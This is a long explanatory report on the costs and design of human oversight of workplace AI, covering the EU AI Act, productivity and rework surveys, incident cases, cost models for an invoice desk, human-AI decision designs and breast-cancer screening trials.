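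The standard exclusions are optional, so two companies with the same AI can have different cover, and each has to read its own policy. The exclusions would probably make no difference to a misdirected supplier payment, because general liability insurance does not usually cover a company's own financial losses. They matter more to a company whose AI advises customers or writes about other people.

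Insurance exclusions also affect who bears the cost of weak oversight. An insurer that covers AI errors has a reason to ask how a company checks its AI, and can charge more if those checks are poor. If the insurer excludes AI errors, it has less reason to ask, and the company carries the risk itself.

### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used to select job applicants or to assess whether people can repay a loan. An AI that only enters supplier invoices would normally fall outside this class.

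Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

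The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

The requirement for authority and support addresses part of the double bind. An employer that gives a reviewer no time to read an application, or punishes her for disagreeing with the AI, would find it hard to argue that it had supported her. But neither article sets a minimum detection rate. A reviewer can have training, authority and a working stop button and still miss most errors. The physicians in Pakistan who followed mistakes planted in ChatGPT's answers had all taken a course on evaluating AI output critically.

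In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and compared the oversight they call for with the evidence on what people can do. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't provide that oversight. Green argues that the policies do harm because they make a flawed system seem safe enough to use, and because they let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the staff who operate it. A legal duty of oversight can create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

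The objection is strongest where a reviewer sees only the AI's recommendation and has little time. It is weaker where people have relevant information that the AI lacks, or can check an answer quickly, as the lawyers in *Mata* could have done. Removing the reviewer also would not by itself make anyone else more accountable.

Green does not propose removing people from these decisions, but would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. Green's proposal concerns governments, but a company could apply the same test to its own reviewers. Before it counted the supervisor's approval as a safeguard, it would have to measure how many of the AI's errors she catches in the time she has, for example by inserting known errors. If she caught only a few, the managers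 who designed the job would have to change it or answer for the errors that got through.

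## The cost of friction and of errors that get through

Once the company has measured what share of the AI's errors the supervisor catches, it can work out whether replacing the clerk has saved money. The account has four parts:

net gain = time saved − checking − rework − (undetected errors × average cost)

Time saved is the work that people no longer do. Checking is the time they spend finding out whether output is right, and rework is the time they spend correcting or redoing it. The company can convert all three into money at its hourly rate of pay, then subtract the price of the AI from the value of the time saved. The clerk's entries also needed checking and correcting, and some of the clerk's errors got through, so only the changes in checking, rework and missed errors count.

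### The account at the invoice desk

Suppose the supervisor caught 80% of the clerk's errors but catches only 30% of the AI's, because she still looks where the clerk used to go wrong. Suppose also that a missed error now costs the company $400 on average, up from $100 with the clerk. The AI's errors could cost more if, for example, the wrong amounts look plausible and stay in the books for months.

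| | Clerk | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a month | 200 | 50 |
| Share caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 35 |
| Average cost of each | $100 | $400 |
| Monthly loss | $4,000 | $14,000 |

The AI makes a quarter as many errors as the clerk but loses the company three and a half times as much. If nobody checked for errors, the clerk's and the AI's would each cost $20,000 a month, so the AI's loss falls to the clerk's level only if the supervisor catches 80% of its errors too. The result also depends on each missed AI error costing $400. If each cost less than about $114, the AI would lose the company less than the clerk does, even with only 30% of its errors caught.

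Saved labour can still outweigh a larger loss. Suppose the clerk cost $6,000 a month and the AI costs $500. The supervisor, whose time is worth $40 an hour, spends 160 hours a month checking and 15 minutes correcting each error she catches. Catching 60% of the AI's errors would take 40 more hours of checking, and catching 80% would take 80 more.

| Monthly cost | Clerk, 80% caught | AI, 30% caught | AI, 60% caught | AI, 80% caught |
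|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | $6,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Checking | $6,400 | $6,400 | $8,000 | $9,600 |
| Correcting caught errors | $1,600 | $150 | $300 | $400 |
| Errors that get through | $4,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $21,050 | $16,800 | $14,500 |

If staff catch 30% of the errors, the company would have done better to keep the clerk. If they catch 60%, it saves $1,200 a month, although missed errors still cost it twice as much as before. If the work had needed two clerks, the AI would be $2,950 a month cheaper even with 30% caught. A company that looked only at the first row would think it was saving $5,500 in every case.

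The cost of undetected errors, the last part of the account, is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows about these errors when they happen. Someone rechecking 1,000 approved entries could expect to find three or four wrong ones, which is too few for a reliable average cost. The average may also depend on rare, expensive errors. Thirty-four errors at $50 and one at $12,300 add up to the same $14,000 as 35 errors at $400. If the $12,300 error happened only once every three months, the AI's missed errors would cost less than the clerk's in most months but more over the year, at about $70,000 compared with $48,000.

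### Time saved, as believed and as measured

Companies often measure time saved by asking staff, who can be badly wrong about it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this. METR, the non-profit AI evaluation group that ran the trial, paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. They described each task in advance, and it was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

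Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The trial came close to measuring the first three parts of the account together. The recorded time included writing instructions for the AI, checking and cleaning up its output, and making changes a project reviewer asked for. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial did not count the reviewers' own time or faults found later.

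The study also covered few developers, and they knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time runs from 2% to 39%, and the AI models date from early 2025.

In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

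METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so it probably underestimated the saving. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but cannot say by how much.

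Staff can also save time on work that is worth little. In a separate survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was asked. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken much longer but matters little to the project. If nobody would have paid for the dashboard without AI, the time spent building it faster should not be counted as a saving.

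Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

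### Rework that lands on someone else

An employee who saves an hour with AI can create an hour's work for the person who receives the result. A company that asks only the first employee will record a gain. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* is the best-known attempt to measure this extra work, based on a 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, such as a polished report without the necessary context. In the survey, 40% of workers said they had received some in the past month, and each case took them about two hours to deal with.

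According to Fortune (2025), just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them. The researchers used the time spent and respondents' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 per employee per month, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since $186 a month comes to $8.9 million a year for 4,000 people and $22 million for all 10,000.

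Most of this cost may not be due to AI. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told AB Magazine that dealing with a piece of workslop takes only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, AI accounts for roughly a sixth of the two hours and costs the company of 10,000 about $1.5 million a year, rather than $9 million.

BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, sells coaching and presents its own product as a remedy for the problem. The survey relies on recipients' memories and on their ability to recognise AI-generated work. Its questions are about bad work, so it cannot measure how much time good AI-generated work saved the same people.

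Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, commissioned a larger survey for its report *Beyond Productivity*. In November 2025, Hanover Research questioned 3,200 people who used AI or encountered it in their daily work at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. According to the report, rework cancels out about 37% of the time that AI saves.

The calculation divides the time respondents spent fixing poor AI output from other people by the time they saved through their own use of AI. If the respondents are typical, the ratio is a reasonable estimate for a whole workforce, because the poor output some employees produce is what others have to fix. Including the time people spend checking and correcting what AI produces for them would raise the ratio. Subtracting the fixing that colleagues' work already needed before AI would lower it. Respondents estimated both quantities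 by choosing from ranges of hours. If people commonly misjudge their own speed with AI, as the developers did, the estimates of time saved are less trustworthy than those of time spent fixing.

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, cite a survey of US desk workers in which 38% had received workslop. Those workers estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. The paper describes this as an old problem with shared technology, which can benefit one person by moving work onto another who doesn't benefit.

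At the invoice desk, this kind of rework might fall to the staff who answer suppliers' complaints. If another department's budget covers their hours, the desk's costs will look lower than they are.

### How much output nobody checks

Rework at least means that someone has noticed a problem. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes, often or very often. In the same study, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who said this was rare.

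The University of Melbourne led the study, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. It is by far the largest of these surveys, with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the school's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), so the answers concern older models.

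The survey cannot show what share of AI output goes unchecked, because the 66% could include both people who skipped one check in a year and people who never check. It also cannot show how much harm results, because accepting a suggested email subject line without evaluating it does almost no harm. The 56% includes only people who found out about a mistake, and it doesn't separate mistakes that a colleague caught in time from those that reached a customer.

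Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of employees had concealed their use of AI or presented AI-generated content as their own. A colleague who checks this work and thinks a person wrote it will look for the mistakes people make, and cannot use what they have learned about the mistakes AI tends to make.

None of these surveys estimates the cost of undetected errors. At the invoice desk, undetected errors made up two thirds of the total cost when 30% of errors were caught. A cost estimate based only on these surveys would therefore omit what may be the largest cost.

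### What collections of incidents can and cannot show

Records of past incidents are one place to look for the missing item. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) draws on the AI Incident Database, where people submit cases supported mostly by news stories. The paper's summary mentions 1,524 reports, but several reports can describe the same event, and the main analysis covers 214 workplace incidents.

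The researchers asked 202 workers what an AI should be like for tasks they knew well, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as practical or imaginative. The AI model GPT-5 then read the news stories and judged which traits each system had shown. An incident counted as a mismatch if the system showed a trait that workers did not want and GPT-5 judged that the incident would not have happened without it. By this test, 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%) involved a mismatch. In the most common mismatch, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise".

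The categories probably explain part of this high share, since few workers would ask for an imprecise system and almost any wrong output can be called imprecise. The researchers also attribute about 74% of the mismatches to developers, because developers in a survey preferred the trait that caused the problem. But they surveyed 197 developers in general, not the people who built the systems in question, so the survey is weak evidence of who was at fault in a particular incident.

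The differences between fields are more useful. In legal work, the typical problem was that systems invented material when lawyers wanted them to stick to what existed. In human resources, systems made quick, final decisions when staff wanted explanations. A company could ask its staff about such preferences before buying a system, when a poor match costs least to avoid.

Incident databases miss mistakes that never reach the news. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate these mistakes by classifying the risks of AI agents at work. They had the AI model GPT-4o mini write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong in 2,078 job tasks. Workers in ten occupations rated the plausibility of a sample of scenarios from their own jobs, giving an average score of 4 out of 5.

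The largest category, at 30.6% of scenarios, was erroneous actions, in which an agent misreads information, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. Misreadings made up 13.9% of all scenarios, bad recommendations 11.3%, and fabrications, such as an invented source, only 0.7%. In 69.5% of the erroneous actions, the agent was assisting a person who could have stopped the error. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that such failures happen between the agent and the human, not inside the model, and that a more accurate model will not be enough to prevent them.

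Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. They attributed 51% of the erroneous actions to the interaction between people and agents, and 45% to the agent's technical capabilities. Across all the scenarios, their breakdown implies that about 47% arose in the interaction. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to consider technical, human and wider social risks, which may have influenced how many of each it wrote. The percentages describe scenarios generated by a language model, not failure rates in real workplaces.

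Invented sources are common in the legal incidents but very rare in the scenarios. The news may over-represent them because a court or a reader can prove that a source does not exist, and the story is easy to tell. An AI's misreading of a contract clause may never be reported. A company that checks only for invented sources may therefore miss the errors that harm it most.

### Incidents and the checks that failed

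In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it was paying about 440,000 Australian dollars. The review examined a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a law professor at the same university with a book that did not exist, and whose title was outside the professor's field. The review also cited other nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

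In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the review's recommendations had not changed.

Neither Deloitte's review before delivery nor the department's review before publication stopped the invented references. Looking up each reference would have shown that some of the works did not exist. Checking 100 references at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, and that staff time would cost little compared with the fee. Rudge didn't need to look up every reference, because he knew the field well enough to find one title odd. The refund is the visible part of the cost. The time both organisations spent on corrections and any loss of confidence in the review are harder to price.

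De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe a similar failure under time pressure. A South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius AI to prepare an urgent court filing, and the tool invented case law. It had supposedly been trained on South African precedents, which may have made its output seem safer, but a tool trained on real cases can still invent one. As in the New York case against the airline Avianca, looking up the cases before filing would have exposed the problem. The delay caused by this check matters more when a filing is urgent, but invented cases are just as damaging.

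According to De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, Amazon's system for managing its Flex drivers, who deliver parcels, collected data on their performance and gave particular weight to punctuality. It then decided whom to dismiss, with little or no human involvement. Some drivers lost their work because the system did not take traffic, bad weather or difficult routes into account.

In the Deloitte and South African cases, people had the chance to check the work and missed the errors. At Amazon, there was seldom anyone who could ask, before a dismissal took effect, why the driver had been late. The system may well have recorded the lateness correctly, so someone needed to check whether it justified dismissing that driver, not only whether the data was right.

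An Amazon engineer said that the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". That may have been true for the company, because drivers bore much of the damage. An account like the one for the invoice desk includes only the organisation's own costs. If the AI underpays a small supplier who does not notice or is afraid to complain, the company will record a saving.

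## Deciding which cases go to the AI and which to a person

So far, the supervisor at the invoice desk has looked at every entry the AI makes, but the company could divide the work in other ways. Under full automation, the company pays every invoice without review. Under selective automation, the AI decides the entries on which it is reliably confident, and the supervisor decides the rest. Under independent parallel judgement, a clerk also enters every invoice without seeing the AI's version, and software compares the two.

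This cost comparison uses the earlier assumptions that a missed error costs $400, the supervisor's time costs $40 an hour, and correcting an error takes 15 minutes. For selective automation, suppose the AI is confident about 8,000 of the 10,000 entries, and these contain 10 of its 50 errors. The supervisor spends her 160 hours on the other 2,000, nearly five minutes on each instead of one, and catches 80% of the 40 errors there. For parallel judgement, suppose the clerk still errs on 2% of invoices, independently of the AI. The clerk's and the AI's entries then differ on about 250 invoices, and both are wrong on about one.

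| Design | Entering invoices | Checking and correcting | Errors that get through | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor reviews everything, catches 30% | $500 | $6,550 | 35 | $21,050 |
| Full automation | $500 | $0 | 50 | $20,500 |
| Selective automation | $500 | $6,720 | 18 | $14,420 |
| Parallel judgement | $6,500 | $2,500 | about 1 | $9,400 |

In this example, reviewing everything badly costs slightly more than reviewing nothing, because the review costs $6,550 and prevents only $6,000 of losses. Parallel judgement costs the least because the clerk has no AI entry to approve without checking. This advantage depends on the clerk and the AI rarely making the same mistake. If a confusing layout led both to enter the same wrong figure on ten invoices, the cost would rise to about $13,000. Parallel judgement also suits invoices better than contract summaries, which take longer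 to write twice and are harder for software to compare.

### What people add to an AI's answer

In a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did no better on average than the better of the two alone. Infosys BPM's *A blueprint for designing a human-AI collaboration model* gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where an AI alone was right 73% of the time and people with the AI were right 69% of the time.

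Results vary considerably around the average. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) emphasises that they depend on the type of task and on whether people or the AI are better at it. In the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Within a single task, people may be better on some cases and the AI on others. If so, an organisation could gain by dividing the cases between them, even if giving people AI advice on every case does not help.

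### An experiment that divided the cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of a larger prize. They could search the web, but the AI model, GPT-4o, could not. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities.

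In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's figure. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by following the AI. But they did worse than the AI where it was confident and better where it was unsure. The researchers' estimates at three points show the pattern:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person decides after seeing the figure |
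|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a statement between a 33% and 69% chance of being true. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%.

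The participants under-responded to the AI mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while weighting the AI's figure properly would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite in professional radiologists, who judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI's too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities better but are more suspicious of outside advice.

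### Predicting a design from one curve

An organisation could automate different sets of cases and tell staff more or less about the AI's view of the others, so there are too many possible designs to test. The researchers' method requires measuring only one curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person is right after seeing that the AI puts the probability at x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability

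max(x, 1 − x)

The best design gives each case to the AI or the person, whichever is more accurate. To predict a design's accuracy, the organisation needs only this curve and a count of how often the AI gives each figure. Economists call such a curve a sufficient statistic, because the organisation doesn't need other facts about behaviour, such as whether people ignore the AI out of pride, distrust or laziness.

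The curve also shows whether to reveal the AI's figure. Suppose the AI gives one statement 24% and another 81%. People who see these figures are right 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the average of the two figures, 52.5%, for both statements, they would be right about 63% of the time. Showing the separate figures is better here because the curve is lowest in the middle. If people had stopped making an effort as soon as the AI seemed confident, the curve could have had a different shape, and hiding some figures might have been better.

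In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five designs. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated statements as zero.

| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person decides with the AI's figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person decides with one of three rough AI figures | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
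| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest without its figure | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest with its figure | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The first-stage curve predicted all five accuracies to within 1.6 percentage points. Selective automation with the AI's figure shown was the best design. It was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half the time people needed to decide every case themselves. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's figure on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

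GPT-4o is now outdated, so the researchers used the same curve to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. Working alone with web access, the newer model was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its figures and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best design would send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by only about 0.4 percentage points. No participants worked with the newer model, so these estimates assume that people would respond to its figures as they did to GPT-4o's. Mistakes or ambiguities in the answer key also accounted for 12 of the 20 apparent errors by the newer model that the researchers inspected.

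The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who has seen a worrying test result may become doubly sure when an AI agrees, even though the AI used the same result. In their model, if the overlap in evidence is small, AI advice helps until the AI is good enough to decide alone. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI does harm, so the organisation should withhold it until the AI improves. With a large overlap, the organisation should never show people the advice and should switch straight from human decisions to automated ones.

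This is a theory, but it suggests which offices the fact-checking result applies to. The fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20). At the invoice desk, the supervisor and the AI read the same page, so she adds most when she knows something that isn't on it, for example that a supplier phoned about a delivery that never arrived.

### Authority and effort

Who has the final say can also affect how hard people work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer that wants to choose the best of several options. An AI identifies the best option with probability E, and an employee finds out which option is which with probability e, which depends on effort. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they know enough, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. If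 the employee's favourite is worth a share α of the best option to the employer, the employer gets on average

- E + (1 − E) × e × α when the AI has authority
- e × α + (1 − e) × E when the employee has authority

When the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only if the AI fails, so there is less reason to do it. Suppose α is 0.9, the employee values the AI's choice half as much as their own favourite, and without an AI they would find the answer 80% of the time. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the model gives these results:

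| AI's success rate (E) | Employee's success rate, AI has authority | Employee's success rate, employee has authority | Value to employer, AI has authority | Value to employer, employee has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 68% | 65% | 71% |
| 60% | 32% | 56% | 72% | 77% |
| 90% | 8% | 44% | 91% | 90% |

Without any AI, the employer would get 72% of the best option's value. The weakest AI therefore makes the result slightly worse, even with the employee in charge, because the loss from the employee's reduced effort outweighs the AI's help. The employer should leave authority with the employee when the AI is middling and give it to the AI when the AI is the strongest.

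Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI to a more reliable one. It might even choose an AI they call "antagonistic", whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work hard to avoid them. Stanford HAI illustrates this with a hiring manager who favours people like themselves. If an unbiased AI ranks the applicants, the manager may read every application to find arguments for a favourite. The employer gets more effort, but the bias remains because the manager still makes the decision.

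Experiments give little support for making an AI worse on purpose. Seeing the AI's figures reduced the fact-checkers' measures of effort by about a tenth, but their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made less effort with the better AI and were about one percentage point less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. An employer can usually protect effort more cheaply by giving people real authority over the cases they receive. The basic model also leaves out the serious risk of an AI being confidently wrong, because it assumes that an AI that fails to find the best option makes no recommendation.

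### Breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening is the best field test of these designs, because many European programmes already use parallel judgement. Two specialists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and further readers settle disagreements. The cancers they look for are rare, present in fewer than 1% of the women screened. An AI can replace one reader, decide which images need two readers, or clear some images without a person reading them.

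The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas. About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports. This is close to the expected 45%, since 100 mammograms need 200 readings with double reading and 110 (90 + 20) with AI support.

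*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
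| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance (the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18), but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit set in advance. The rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that most of the radiologists were experienced.

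MASAI kept at least one human reader for every image, whereas a Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested selective automation. The AI labelled low-risk examinations as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the others with its help, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The trial covered 31,301 women, and the AI cleared about two thirds of the examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the number of women called back for further tests rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit set for the trial. These extra tests offset part of the saving in reading time by adding work for the clinics that do them, and they caused worry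 for the women.

UK researchers have studied using AI to replace the second reader in breast screening. In a simulation on past mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's AI would cut reading time by 32% and raise detection by 17.7%. A simulation may underestimate how often the AI and the remaining reader disagree, so Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers settle 8,732 disputed cases from a sample of 50,000 women (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). The final decisions were no worse than those of two human readers, within a margin of 5%. But a third expert had to settle disagreements more often when one of the two readers was an AI, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*.

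An AI can also check cases that people have cleared. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes Scotland's GEMINI study, in which two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked again. The researchers also compared 17 ways of using the AI. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that the best balance came from letting it replace one reader and also provide this extra check.

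*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a larger but less controlled study, supports the same conclusion. It covers 463,094 women in Germany. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

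A trial that began in November 2026 should allow a more direct comparison of designs. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says nearly 700,000 women will take part in the trial, called EDITH, over three years. The trial will test whether most images need only one specialist. According to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026), in one group the AI grades images before the specialists see them, and in another it checks them afterwards. A person will look at every image.

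In cancer screening, the AI gives every case a risk score, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. Most offices lack both advantages. A company that wants to divide its cases in the same way has to create its own evidence of what the AI got wrong, and this becomes part of the supervisor's job.

### The supervisor's new job

Under selective automation, the supervisor no longer approves everything, but someone has to decide which entries she sees. A review is worth its cost if

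p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the entry is wrong, d is the share of errors she catches, L is the loss from a missed error and k is the cost of checking. With a check of nearly five minutes (k = $3.20), a detection rate of 80% and a loss of $400, she should review entries with more than a 1% chance of error. If an error would cost $4,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A single confidence threshold for all invoices would therefore be a mistake, and large payments need a stricter one.

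Thresholds also need to be checked and adjusted over time. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of screening designs, describes one study that chose its threshold to produce the usual number of disputed cases and another that took a fixed value from outside data. When Google's AI ran at 12 NHS sites, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that accuracy varies so much between studies that a programme should test an AI on its own patients before adopting it. An invoice desk should likewise test an AI on its own invoices first, and repeat the test after every update.

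The supervisor also has to check a random sample of the automated entries, because otherwise nobody would notice if the AI got worse at them. If she checks n entries and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below 0.25%, she would need 1,200 entries without an error, or 400 a month for three months. She must check these entries thoroughly, because if she catches only 30% of the errors, she will estimate the error rate at about 30% of its true value.

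Most of the remaining work is exceptions, because the AI takes the easy entries. Each exception takes longer, so a target based on her old speed would push her back to glancing at entries. Doing only hard cases may also change her sense of what a normal invoice looks like, which adds to the risk of losing skill. She needs the authority to reject an entry, hold a payment and take a whole category of invoices back from the AI.

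When an AI takes over a clerk's work, someone has to replace the checks that the clerk made without being asked. A clerk who enters invoices may notice that a supplier has started billing twice a month, or hear from the warehouse that a delivery was short. These checks aren't in the job description, so the company should ask the clerk about them beforehand and assign each useful one to a person or a piece of software.

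Staff also monitor one another. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, model a team in which each worker sees whether the previous one made an effort. A worker who slacks can expect the next to do the same, in which case the project will probably fail and everyone loses their reward. This threat weakens if an AI may take the next place, because the AI works whatever the others do. In a team of three, the employer therefore never replaces the middle worker, who passes on the information, and has to pay the first two workers more. Cheng and colleagues assume that the AI always does its task properly, so their theory covers lost motivation but not lost error detection, and a company whose AI makes mistakes could suffer both.

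### When the AI is confidently wrong

Selective automation removes people from the cases where the AI is confident, so nobody sees its confident errors before they take effect. Agarwal and colleagues could limit this risk because they had the right answers to thousands of statements and used them to adjust the AI's confidence figures. Without such data, a company has only the AI's stated confidence, which often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

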